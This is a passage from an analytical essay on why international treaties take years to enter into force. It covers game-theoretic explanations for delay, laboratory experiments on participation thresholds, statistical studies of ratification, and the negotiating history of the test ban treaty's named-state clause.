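Suppose a government thinks a treaty has a 60 per cent chance of bringing it a gain of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of a loss of 8. Joining today is worth 2.8 on average, so the government would join if it had to choose between now and never. But if it will learn in a year which outcome to expect, it can wait and join only if the treaty would bring a gain. Waiting is worth about 5.7 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, so the government does better by waiting even though it already expects the treaty to be worthwhile.

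Waiting is worth less when a government can easily leave a treaty. If the government could join now and leave after a bad year with a total loss of 0.5, joining now would be worth 5.8, slightly more than waiting. A withdrawal clause might therefore bring ratifications forward, but it would also let parties leave when the treaty becomes a burden.

A government waiting for information from a scientific report or an election will get it whether or not anyone ratifies. But if states can learn what they need only by seeing the treaty in operation, each would like the others to try it first, and the delay can become a waiting game over who bears the risk.

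### Telling the explanations apart

All these mechanisms can produce the same ten-year gap between adoption and entry into force, but they imply different government responses when circumstances change.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent decisions | A state's chance of ratifying is the same whoever else has ratified | States change their plans after another state ratifies |
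| Waiting for another state to pay | Remaining states lose interest once the treaty is sure to take effect without them | Many states go on joining after entry into force |
| Holding out over terms | States make specific demands and ratify soon after getting a concession | States ratify although nobody has offered them anything |
| Cascade | Each ratification raises the chance of the next, especially among states that follow the one that moved | States ratify together after an outside event, whoever went before |
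| Keeping the choice open | States move when a particular uncertainty ends, and sooner if withdrawal is easy | Delay continues long after the answer is known |

Ratifications just after a treaty enters into force are especially useful for distinguishing free riding from a cascade. A state that was waiting for another state to supply the last ratification has what it wanted and should stay out, whereas in a cascade new ratifications should continue. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than they needed. This counts against free riding as a general explanation of delay, though free riding may still explain delay in a particular treaty or by the largest states.

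Ratifications that come close together can look like a cascade even when each government is responding separately to the same event, such as a disaster or a summit. Granovetter borrows a similar example from Max Weber, in which people in a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain, not because they are copying one another. To show a cascade, a study would have to find that governments responded to earlier ratifications as well as to the shared event.

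The order of ratification cannot settle the matter by itself either. One can always assign the fifth state to ratify a joining point of four, but this is circular, as Granovetter admits. Testing the model requires using characteristics known beforehand to predict the joining points of states that have yet to decide. Granovetter describes an attempt to do this for the spread of family planning in Korean villages, using eighteen villages to estimate joining points and five to check the predictions. The cascade model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when personal characteristics explained more than half of the variation in joining points, and worse when they explained less. Some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance, which makes the successes less impressive.

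Holding out is harder to detect from ratification dates alone, because a government that wants a concession may blame the delay on its parliament's timetable. Better evidence would be a record of what the government asked for, what it received and how soon afterwards it ratified.

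## Laboratory experiments and a survey of negotiators

Outsiders can rarely tell from ratification dates why a government held back, because they cannot see how it weighed the treaty's costs and benefits. In a laboratory, researchers set the costs and benefits themselves and pay participants according to their choices. They can then change one rule and see whether behaviour changes.

### Six people choose a threshold

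McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had groups choose their own threshold before anyone decided whether to join. Seventy-two people played in fixed groups of six for twenty rounds. Each person began a round with 10 points and could give them up to supply a public good. In half the groups, a contribution could give 4.5 points to each of the six members, including the contributor, so someone who contributed alone would lose 5.5 points. In the other half, a contribution could give 5 points to three members and 4 to the other three.

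Each round began with a vote on the minimum number of members the agreement needed, from one to six. People had sixty seconds to vote, and could see one another's current choices and change their own. The number with the most votes became the threshold. People then had another sixty seconds to join or refuse, and could not reverse their decision. If too few joined, the agreement failed and nobody contributed. The screen showed how many had joined, refused or not yet decided, so people knew when their own refusal would make the agreement fail.

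In half the groups of each kind, every contribution earned the group points, so the group earned most when all six members joined. With equal payoffs, each member then finished with 27 points. In the remaining groups, only the first three contributions earned points, so the group earned most when exactly three members joined. The "best threshold" in the table is the one with the highest total earnings, six in the first case and three in the second.

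| | Every contribution pays | Only the first three pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for the best threshold | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which groups adopted it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Agreements formed after they adopted it | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with an agreement of any kind | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When everyone's contribution counted, the threshold worked much as the formal models predict. McEvoy and colleagues compare the 87.5 per cent with 22, 57.9 and 60.5 per cent in three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no such threshold. Those games also differed in other ways, so the threshold may explain only part of the large gap.

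The software also made players abandon any agreement that fell short of its threshold, whereas Barrett questions whether states would really abandon a treaty that was one member short. If five of the six players in a group with equal payoffs had joined, they could have earned 22.5 points each by contributing anyway, but the rules prevented this. By Barrett's formula, a threat to abandon the agreement is believable in this game only for groups of up to three. The near-perfect record of the six-member threshold therefore depends on a commitment that governments would find hard to make.

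### Why people blocked agreements that paid them

A threshold of three would have been believable even without the software, because two people could not have gained by contributing on their own. Yet groups that adopted this threshold failed to reach it more than half the time.

In groups with equal payoffs, members of a three-member agreement finished with 13.5 points and outsiders with 23.5. Without an agreement, everyone kept 10. A person whose decision was critical therefore gave up 3.5 points by refusing. Of the 31 failures, 29 resulted from refusals by people who had voted for a threshold of three or more, and 18 of those had voted for exactly three.

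McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to inequality aversion, meaning that some people will accept a loss to avoid ending up behind others. A member trails three of the other five players by 10 points each, an average gap of 6. In their model, someone who dislikes an average gap of 1 point as much as losing about 0.6 points would rather have no agreement. Such a person might still vote for a threshold of three, hoping to stay outside the agreement, and then refuse to join after three others have already stayed out. A government that supports a treaty at the conference and never ratifies it may be doing something similar.

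In fixed groups, people might also block one agreement to improve their chances of free-riding on the next. The same economists later ran a version in which nobody met the same group twice. This removes most of that motive, but people still often blocked profitable agreements.

Dislike of free riders also affected the voting. When three contributions were enough, 27 per cent of votes were still for a threshold of six. With equal payoffs, that threshold leaves members with the same 13.5 points as before, but each person who would have stayed outside gets 10 fewer. Groups adopted the threshold of six in 31 rounds. Groups with equal payoffs reached it in all 12 of their rounds, while those with unequal payoffs reached it in only 10 of 19. With three groups of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but states are far more unequal than these players were.

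The order of decisions also matters. In Barrett's model, states decide in turn and the last ones join, but laboratory participants who decided last often refused. There is some evidence that people try to opt out before others do. McEvoy found in *Not It* that people opted out of a coalition more quickly when free riding paid more.

Gerber and colleagues tested whether groups reach agreement more often when not everyone has to join. They compared a unanimity rule with one that allowed partial participation and one that fell back on partial participation if unanimity failed. The two weaker rules did not increase the number of agreements, at least in these small groups.

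### Ten people without a threshold

Thresholds are meant to solve the problem that few states will join a treaty without them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested whether few people join when there is no threshold, using 500 students in groups of ten. Contributions became more costly as they grew, and the group would have done best if each person gave 50.

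In one version, anyone could join a coalition whose members had to contribute whatever was best for them as a group, while outsiders could contribute what they liked. The model predicted coalitions of three members, and they averaged 3.5. Contributions by members and outsiders together averaged 12.1, about the same as the 12.3 in groups with no coalition. The coalitions did somewhat better in the last five rounds.

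In a second version, members had to contribute only half as much. In theory, six members should have joined, but the average was 3.2 and contributions fell to 8.5. If governments behave the same way, weakening a treaty's obligations will not necessarily lead more of them to join.

Participation rose to 5.1 members when people could join first and set the terms afterwards. Each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. Contributions averaged 14.8. Larger coalitions fell further short of what would have been best for their members as a group. This procedure is closer to a framework convention, which states join before they negotiate detailed obligations, than to a treaty with fixed terms.

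Average contributions were highest, at 22.1, when all ten people had to take part in setting the minimum. Some groups reached the best possible level, but in others a few people kept proposing low minimums, which bound everyone else in the group. The average was still less than half of the best possible level, and no conference can compel states to take part in this way.

### Did anyone start a cascade?

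Under an ordinary threshold, a state can still benefit from staying outside the treaty after it takes effect. In a tipping game, once enough players contribute, each of the others does better by contributing too.

In an experiment with 300 students, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups of five choose between a tipping game and an ordinary public-good game. In the ordinary game, players could keep 5 tokens or give them up so that each player, including themselves, received 2. If all five contributed, each earned 10, but a player always earned more by keeping the tokens. In the tipping game, only contributors received the benefits.

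Most of the groups voted publicly four times on which game to play, and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote. When full contribution paid 10 in either game, eleven of the twenty groups chose the tipping game at the first vote, and the other nine switched to it at the second. In another twenty groups, an extra cost reduced the payoff from full contribution in the tipping game to 8. All twenty chose the ordinary game at the first vote, and ten chose it at every later vote, even as contributions among groups playing it fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last.

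All the groups that voted for the tipping game reached full contribution. In the costlier version, a player gained from contributing only if at least three others also contributed. A majority vote showed that at least three of the five players had publicly backed the game, which gave doubters good reason to expect contributions. Another twenty groups had to play both games once before voting, so they first played without that signal. Five of these groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of those five chose it when they later voted.

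Players who could start a cascade usually did, and they always did after a public vote. However, the game is only loosely comparable to ratification. Players chose simultaneously in each round and all had the same tipping point, so the game could not reproduce Granovetter's fragile chains, in which one person's failure to act stops everyone who would have followed. Players also risked little money by trying to start a cascade. Even in the costlier version, a player who contributed alone lost 5 tokens, worth 50 cents, and could try again in the next round.

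Barrett and Dannenberg compare the groups that stuck with the ordinary game to governments that spent more than fifty years trying to directly limit how much oil tankers discharged into the sea. In the 1970s, governments switched to equipment standards, which ports could enforce by turning away tankers that did not comply. The standards cost more, but once enough ports had adopted them, shipowners and other ports had a reason to follow. If the comparison is right, part of the delay came from negotiating the wrong kind of treaty, before any threshold could matter.

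Governments cannot always create such a game by adding trade measures. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a public good could help or hurt, depending partly on how much the players could gain from cooperating on trade.

### What climate negotiators prefer

The people in these experiments were mostly interchangeable, and those in the threshold experiment often agreed on the threshold, but climate negotiators disagree about it. In *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, Martin Kesternich surveyed delegates from around the world about the threshold for a future climate treaty and found three positions. Delegates from small countries preferred a large minimum membership, as described earlier. Those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters.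 Those from countries in transition wanted a low emissions threshold, which would let the treaty enter into force without their countries.

One would expect the last preference from governments that hope to free ride, or at least do not want others to wait for them. It also fits the model by Weikard and colleagues. The industrialised countries' preference is harder to interpret, because a club of large emitters would bind many of them but also their main competitors.

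These categories do not separate large emitters from small ones. China is the largest emitter but is not usually classed as industrialised in climate talks, while Iceland is industrialised but emits very little. The survey suggests that a country's position shapes its preferred threshold, but it does not isolate the effect of emissions. Delegates may also have repeated their governments' bargaining positions, and they do not decide whether their countries ratify.

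### From sixty seconds to several years

The experiments provide useful evidence on whether a threshold can raise participation, because they give people a real incentive to free ride and some still cooperate when a refusal would make the agreement fail. It is less clear how far the result extends to a large treaty. Participants reached the threshold of six in 82 of 86 attempts. If they had decided independently, each would have joined about 99.2 per cent of the time. A treaty that needed forty-four equally willing states would then get all of them only about 70 per cent of the time.

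None of the players resembled a major state. In the threshold experiment, players differed by design at most in whether they earned 5 points or 4 from each contribution, and every member counted once towards the threshold. No player could undo the others' work from outside or demand a side payment before joining. The results are therefore better evidence about count thresholds among similar states than about weighted or named-state thresholds.

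The experiments provide very little evidence about delay. Participants in the threshold experiment had one minute to decide, and the software counted silence as refusal. A group that fell one short started again with a new vote. In contrast, a state whose ratification is needed can wait for years without ever refusing. Refusal in the laboratory was also final for the round, whereas a government that rejects a treaty may lose the next election to a party that supports it.

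Students in the experiments also decide for themselves, whereas a president who wants a treaty to take effect may depend on senators whose main concern is whether to give the president a success before an election.

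## Statistical studies of how fast states ratify

Ratification dates are public, so researchers can study real delays, including those that parliaments and elections cause. The fifteen treaties below show how much the wait varies. They are not a representative sample, so their average wait would be a poor estimate for treaties in general.

| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | In force | Years |
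| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Test Ban | 5 Aug 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and United Kingdom | 10 Oct 1963 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | 1 Jul 1968 | The same three and 40 others | 5 Mar 1970 | 1.7 |
| Law of the Sea | 30 Apr 1982 | 60 | 16 Nov 1994 | 12.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 Sep 1987 | 11, with two-thirds of consumption | 1 Jan 1989 | 1.3 |
| Rights of the Child | 20 Nov 1989 | 20 | 2 Sep 1990 | 0.8 |
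| Migrant Workers | 18 Dec 1990 | 20 | 1 Jul 2003 | 12.5 |
| Chemical Weapons | 3 Sep 1992 | 65 | 29 Apr 1997 | 4.7 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 10 Sep 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force | 30 so far |
| Watercourses | 21 May 1997 | 35 | 17 Aug 2014 | 17.2 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 11 Dec 1997 | 55, with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 16 Feb 2005 | 7.2 |
| Ballast Water | 13 Feb 2004 | 30, with 35% of shipping tonnage | 8 Sep 2017 | 13.6 |
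| Hong Kong (ship recycling) | 15 May 2009 | 15, with 40% of tonnage and enough recycling capacity | 26 Jun 2025 | 16.1 |
| Paris Agreement | 12 Dec 2015 | 55, with 55% of global emissions | 4 Nov 2016 | 0.9 |
| Nuclear Weapons Prohibition | 7 Jul 2017 | 50 | 22 Jan 2021 | 3.5 |
| High Seas | 19 Jun 2023 | 60 | 17 Jan 2026 | 2.6 |

For the first two treaties, the adoption date is the day states first signed. The intervals include any waiting period after the last necessary ratification, which was ninety days for the nuclear weapons prohibition, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, and two years for the Hong Kong convention.

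The number of ratifications a treaty requires is a poor predictor of how long it takes to enter into force. The Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Migrant Workers Convention both required twenty, but the latter took sixteen times as long. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement had similar entry-into-force formulas but took very different lengths of time to meet them. The High Seas Treaty needed nearly twice as many ratifications as the Watercourses Convention and got them in a fraction of the time. Even a treaty that requires ratification by particular states can enter into force quickly if those states have already agreed among themselves, as the three nuclear powers had on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

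### Measuring the chance of ratification

Researchers mostly use event-history analysis, also called survival analysis, to explain such differences. It estimates the chance that a state ratifies in a given year if it has not yet done so. Suppose a hundred states could join a treaty, twenty ratify in the first year and sixteen of the remaining eighty ratify in the second. Fewer states ratified in the second year, but the chance that a remaining state would ratify was 20 per cent in both years. The method estimates how this chance changes with a country's income, its constitution or its neighbours' decisions. It also takes account of the sixty-four states that have not ratified when the study ends, which an average of completed waits would leave out, just as an average for treaties in force would leave out the test ban.

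Most of the studies cover environmental treaties. *The Participation Dilemma*, by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, surveys this literature and describes a shift from counting how many treaties each country had ratified to using event-history methods. A count doesn't show when a country ratified treaties or which ones it joined.

### What slows ratification at home

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, applied a yearly version of the method to 220 environmental treaties open to all states. Their data cover 162 countries from 1950 to 2000. Each of the 538,036 observations is one country's position on one treaty in one year, and fewer than one in a hundred contains a ratification.

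They found that a constitutional requirement for a supermajority in the legislature, like the two-thirds vote in the US Senate, makes ratification less likely. A requirement for a simple majority had no clear effect. Their estimates imply that the yearly odds of ratifying (the chance of ratifying divided by the chance of not ratifying) are about 43 per cent lower in a country that needs a supermajority than in one that needs a simple majority. If the country that needs a simple majority had a 4 per cent chance of ratifying each year, the one that needs a supermajority would have about a 2.3 per cent chance. Over ten years, their chances would be 34 and 21 per cent, respectively.

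Spilker and Koubi checked that the United States alone does not account for this result. The evidence is still limited because the study applies the constitutional rules in force in 2007 to every year back to 1950. Countries that require a supermajority may also be warier of treaties in general, so the study may be attributing the effect of that wariness to the voting rule.

Ratification also depends on a treaty's content. Spilker and Koubi call a treaty "hard" if it has at least two of three features: quantitative targets, provisions for monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The yearly odds of ratification were almost 24 per cent lower for hard treaties than for others. They were also about 42 per cent lower for treaties on global problems such as climate change than for those on domestic ones such as local wildlife, as one would expect if free riding slows ratification.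 Treaties that offered technical or financial help to developing countries had higher odds of ratification.

These effects add up. In Spilker and Koubi's model, a country is more than twice as likely to ratify a treaty in a given year when the treaty is soft and ratification needs only a simple majority as when the treaty is hard and ratification needs a supermajority.

Studies disagree about whether every kind of strictness deters states. According to Bellelli and colleagues, a 2013 study of about 200 environmental agreements by Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi found that tighter obligations reduced participation but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. Part of the disagreement probably arises because researchers have to decide from a treaty's text how demanding it is.

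Governments can also get quick ratifications by agreeing to very little. According to an earlier critique quoted in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a study of participation in environmental agreements, governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution then increased. Such a treaty would appear successful in a study that measures only the speed of ratification.

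Elections also affect when states ratify. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Cazals and Sauquet, who used daily data on 41 global environmental agreements and 99 countries. Developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections and developed countries soon after. The data end in 1999, and voters' views of environmental treaties may have changed since.

### Signatures are a weak guide to ratification

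In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and found that signature and ratification have different causes. States that took a larger part in the negotiations, measured by the size of their diplomatic missions, were more likely to sign but not reliably more likely to ratify. A long list of signatories therefore does not necessarily mean that a treaty will soon take effect.

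Elsig and Milewicz attribute this to the diplomats. A negotiator who has spent years on a text, winning some clauses and trading away others, has a personal stake in it and feels some obligation to the colleagues who made concessions in return. These negotiators urge their governments to sign, but they have much less influence over the parliament that later considers the treaty. Established Western democracies dominate the list of the most frequent signatories, while new democracies in Eastern Europe lead the list for ratification.

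States that sign a treaty quickly may still be slow to ratify it. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention against the financing of terrorism in 1999, and 42 states had signed it before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within three months of the attacks, it had 131 signatories, but many of them were slow to ratify it.

Other governments' support might still help a treaty through a sceptical parliament. Legislators often know little about a treaty's merits, and broad support abroad is some evidence that it is workable. Bellelli and colleagues place Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2018) among the researchers who treat formal commitment as such a signal to audiences at home and abroad. The same researchers found that countries with more veto players (people or bodies able to block ratification) were less likely to ratify Kyoto.

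If Elsig and Milewicz are right, however, legislators should give signatures less weight, because they may partly reflect how hard delegations worked on the text. Ratification is better evidence, because a government usually has to overcome some opposition at home to ratify.

### Do states follow one another?

Most of this research finds that one state's ratification makes others more likely to ratify. Spilker and Koubi find that ten more ratifications by other countries are associated with roughly 20 per cent higher odds that a country ratifies in a given year. A higher share of ratifications within a country's own region also raises its odds. Ratification by countries at a similar income level has no measurable effect in their table, although Spilker and Koubi describe it as a deterrent.

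In earlier work on more than 200 agreements, Bellelli and colleagues estimated that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. They also report Wagner's 2016 estimate that states' influence on one another shortened the time to ratify the Montreal Protocol by an average of 208 days, or 12 per cent. Economic dependence seems to have contributed most to that effect. The protocol is unusual because it restricted trade with states that did not join.

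These findings seem to fit a cascade much better than a waiting game, in which each ratification would make the remaining states less inclined to act. But they probably overstate how much states copy one another. An attractive treaty will have many early ratifications and many later ones even if no government looks at what the others do. Spilker and Koubi's model includes several features of each treaty but no measure of its overall appeal. Neighbours may also be responding to the same event rather than to one another. Researchers try to address this by relating a state's decision to ratifications in earlier years, which rules out some coincidences but not a regional campaign lasting several years.

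Which countries influence a state's ratification also varies with the treaty. Bellelli and colleagues cite Sauquet's finding that neighbours had no significant effect on ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, while partners in green investment projects did.

### The pull of major states

Several of the studies in Bellelli and colleagues' survey find that ratification by large countries has a particularly strong effect on others. In *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, Schneider and Urpelainen (2013) studied a treaty on which two major powers disagreed, the 2000 Cartagena Protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms. The European Union promoted it to spread its precautionary approach, while the United States opposed it as a threat to farm exports. States that depended heavily on one of the two, economically or diplomatically, were more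 likely to take that side when deciding whether to ratify.

A major state can therefore delay a treaty even under a count threshold by discouraging other states from ratifying, and it can also speed one up. The size of the effect is uncertain because Schneider and Urpelainen studied only one treaty, and states that trade heavily with Europe may already have shared its views on food safety. The direction of the effect is plausible, and their case is useful because a simple count of earlier ratifications would not show this influence.

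A separate question is when major states themselves ratify. In *Cooperation by Treaty*, Milewicz and Snidal (2016) examine how ratification patterns relate to the behaviour of the United States. They argue that states have more reason to ratify when they can influence both a treaty's terms and whether others accept it. This would help explain Spilker and Koubi's finding that countries with larger economies are more likely to ratify, since those countries tend to get more of what they want in the text. It would also mean that a major state is most likely to delay the treaties it failed to shape.

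Environmental treaties may be a poor guide to weapons treaties, because joining a weapons treaty can leave a state exposed to an enemy that does not join. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* applies survival analysis to the three treaties on inhumane conventional weapons. It argues that democracies, and states in regions where many others have ratified, are more willing to join, but that an insecure external environment impedes or delays ratification. For a state with hostile neighbours, what most states in its region do may matter less than what one rival does.

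### How a threshold can both speed and delay a treaty

The United Nations manual on treaty clauses associates demanding thresholds with delay. *Reaching for the Threshold*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in October 2025, instead claims in its full title that minimum participation rules "facilitate" ratification. The article describes these rules as provision-point mechanisms, in which a contribution counts only if the total reaches a set level, which is the assurance effect described earlier.

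Bellelli and colleagues report that Leinaweaver (2012) studied 55 environmental agreements and found that those with precise targets and participation thresholds received more ratifications. The suggested reason is that such terms make the commitment more credible.

One of the two claims is about how readily each state ratifies, and the other is about when the treaty takes effect. A threshold can lead every state to ratify sooner and still delay the date the treaty takes effect.

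Suppose 190 states could join a treaty. If the threshold is ten ratifications and each state ratifies at a rate of 3 per cent a year, the treaty takes effect after 1.8 years on average. If a threshold of sixty reassures governments enough to double the rate to 6 per cent, the treaty takes effect after 6.3 years. It then has sixty parties, while the treaty with the lower threshold would have about thirty-three by that time. Without the reassurance, reaching sixty would take 12.6 years.

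Whether the later start is justified depends on what a treaty can achieve with few parties. A human rights treaty may do some good with ten members, but ten states that give up a weapon while their rivals keep it may be worse off than before.

The explanations for delay also predict different patterns as a treaty approaches its threshold. If states mainly want assurance that they will have enough partners, ratification should speed up as the threshold nears and continue after it is reached. If states ratify only because they are pivotal, ratification should speed up before the threshold and fall sharply afterwards. In a waiting game, it should slow down just before the threshold. Spilker and Koubi's model cannot distinguish these patterns because it includes the number of states that have ratified but not the number the treaty needed.

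### Negotiators choose the threshold

All comparisons between treaties with high and low thresholds share a weakness, which is that negotiators choose the threshold knowing a good deal about how hard ratification will be. If they set high thresholds for the most difficult subjects, those treaties will be slow even if the threshold itself causes no delay.

There is some evidence that states choose thresholds according to a treaty's subject. In a student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) coded the thresholds of 74 multilateral treaties as low if they required only a number of ratifications, and as high if they required ratification by particular states or groups of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had a high threshold, but all six trade agreements did. Nearly all the security treaties with high thresholds concerned nuclear weapons.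 The samples are small and three of the treaties required a judgement call, so the exact shares matter less than the contrast between subjects. One possible reason for the contrast is that states lose little materially when another government mistreats its own citizens, but can lose a great deal if a rival keeps testing nuclear weapons.

The bias can also run the other way. Negotiators who expect few governments to ratify may set a low threshold to give the treaty a chance, and it may still enter into force slowly. This possibility matters when interpreting KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, which compares fifty agreements. Its 29 intellectual property treaties had a median threshold of five and a median wait of 3.6 years, while the other 21 agreements had a median threshold of twenty and a median wait of 1.9 years. These figures do not show that raising a threshold shortens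 the wait, because the two groups also differ in subject, period and the number of governments that cared about them.

Researchers can compare treaties on the same subject or adjust for how strict each one is. This helps, but Bellelli and colleagues point out that the main databases of environmental treaties do not classify their characteristics in detail. No database records how much reluctance the negotiators sensed, which is the factor that most needs adjusting for. A proper experiment would assign thresholds to treaties at random, but no conference would agree to that. Standard clauses come a little closer to such an experiment. The International Labour Organization usually keeps its default of two ratifications, so its negotiators mostly do not tailor the number to the treaty. But because the number hardly varies, researchers cannot use these treaties to learn what effect a different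 threshold would have.

Bilateral treaties offer a partial check on whether thresholds cause delay, because all of them need ratification by both states. Haftel and Thompson note in *Delayed Ratification* (2011) that only multilateral treaties have a threshold that negotiators must settle. Many bilateral investment treaties remain unratified, and differences in the threshold cannot explain why some are slow and others fast. Elsig and Milewicz quote Haftel and Thompson as finding that governments most often fail to foresee obstacles when political systems are unpredictable. Domestic politics can evidently produce long delays even when the threshold does not vary.

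Another approach is to follow a single treaty as its ratifications approach the threshold. Its text and subject stay the same, which removes much of the problem. However, the most willing states usually ratify first, so the states that remain when the total nears sixty are more reluctant than the early ones. Ratification could therefore slow down even if the approaching threshold encouraged every remaining state to join.

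For a treaty that requires ratification by named states, the hardest question is what would have happened under another rule. By September 2025, 178 states had ratified the test ban treaty, including 35 of the 44 whose ratification it requires, according to the CTBTO (2025), the organisation preparing to run it. If the treaty had required any sixty ratifications instead, and states had ratified on the same dates, it would have been in force for many years. But some governments may have ratified early because they knew that the treaty would not bind them until it also bound the nuclear powers. No statistical method can determine from the ratification dates alone what those governments would have done under a different rule.

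## Treaties that needed particular named states

Negotiating records can fill part of that gap, because they show which other rules governments considered and who rejected them. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) gives a detailed account of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations. Rebecca Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva and interviewed several ambassadors. She had also campaigned for a test ban and thinks the treaty's entry-into-force clause was a mistake, so her view of what governments would have accepted calls for more caution than her account of what they proposed.

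### What Article XIV requires

Under Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) describes these as the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list therefore includes Peru, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as the United States and Russia.

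The article also barred entry into force before 24 September 1998, two years after the treaty opened for signature, to leave time for building a monitoring network and passing national laws. If the treaty was still not in force a year later, the states that had ratified could call a conference to look for ways to speed up ratification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV*, a commentary on the clause, stresses that such a conference cannot waive the list. The ratifying states also cannot amend the list while the treaty is not in force.

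States had held fourteen conferences on bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force by September 2025. At the fourteenth, El Salvador asked what message states were sending by delivering statements to a practically empty room (Bjertén, 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*).

### Why the nuclear powers wanted a list

Governments negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. They mainly wanted to stop eight states from testing. Five were the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had not joined that treaty and were believed to be able to make nuclear weapons. Nearly all other states had already promised not to acquire such weapons,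 so a test ban would change little for them.

Most delegations would have accepted a rule requiring only a set number of ratifications, as in the then-recent Chemical Weapons Convention. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that such a rule would not guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. Russia and China also insisted on binding India, Israel and Pakistan from the start. The United States wanted all five recognised nuclear powers to be bound but was more flexible about other states. Egypt and other Arab governments wanted a strict rule to bind Israel.

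The governments that wanted the strict rule had different reasons. Johnson reports that China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia had less to fear from India, and she suspects its real worry was that China might stay out if India did. Britain hoped the rule would reassure Pakistan, which could sign knowing that the treaty would not bind it before it bound India. Britain also hoped that India, then alone outside the treaty, might give in.

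Naming the eight states was the obvious solution, but in March 1996 Britain informally suggested a formula that covered them without listing them. Japan and South Africa feared that this would give India, Israel and Pakistan a recognised nuclear status, which Egypt was determined to deny Israel. India and Israel objected to being singled out, and some of the five nuclear powers disliked sharing a category with the other three. Israel was willing, however, to appear on a list of more than forty states with nuclear technology. A long list could therefore bind the eight without identifying them as the target.

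Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the conference's test ban talks, first tried a different long list. His draft of 28 May 1996 required ratification by 37 states that were to host certain monitoring facilities. He later described this as a placeholder, meant to push delegations into finding something better. Russia said it was satisfied and regarded the clause as final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network. The final text listed states with reactors instead of hosts of monitoring facilities, but it still required all eight.

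It is unclear whether the treaty would have collapsed without this clause. China's ambassador later confirmed that binding the three was a very important aim, but he never called it a condition for signing, although he described some other demands that way. A former American official told Johnson of a memo in which Russia suggested that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If this one recollection is correct, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India. Few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew of the memo.

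### What India objected to

India had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954, but by 1996 it wanted the ban tied to disarmament. That January, it proposed that the treaty take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban alone would freeze each country's weapons programme at its current level and so preserve the lead of the five recognised nuclear powers. Those powers could also keep improving their weapons through laboratory work and computer simulations, because the treaty banned only explosions.

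India also objected to Article XIV, which it saw as an attempt to coerce a country that had not agreed to the treaty. On 20 June 1996, before the negotiators had finished the list of required states, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India could not accept restraints on its capability while other countries refused to give up their nuclear weapons. Some delegations doubted that India's disarmament proposals were sincere, because its nuclear establishment was pressing for tests.

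The American analyst George Perkovich warned that month that making the treaty depend on India would be self-defeating if India was unlikely to join. He also expected the requirement to start a political fight within India that would make it harder for a later government to change course. India then blocked consensus in Geneva, and Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) gives the vote on 10 September 1996 as 158 to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The assembly could adopt the treaty over India's opposition but could not bring it into force.

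### The rules that negotiators rejected

Between 1993 and 1996, governments put forward many other rules. The table applies the main ones to the ratifications in place in November 2026.

| Proposed rule | Main supporters | Would it be met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 30 ratifications | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 ratifications | Australia, Indonesia | Yes |
| 40 ratifications, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
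| 65 ratifications, including all states with reactors or nuclear research programmes | Russia | No |
| All members of the Conference on Disarmament | United Kingdom, France, Austria | No |
| 95 per cent of a list | United States | No |
| A list that a conference could waive after two years, once the five nuclear powers had ratified | United States | No |
| A list that each ratifying state could waive for itself | Australia, earlier Mexico | Yes, for states that chose to |
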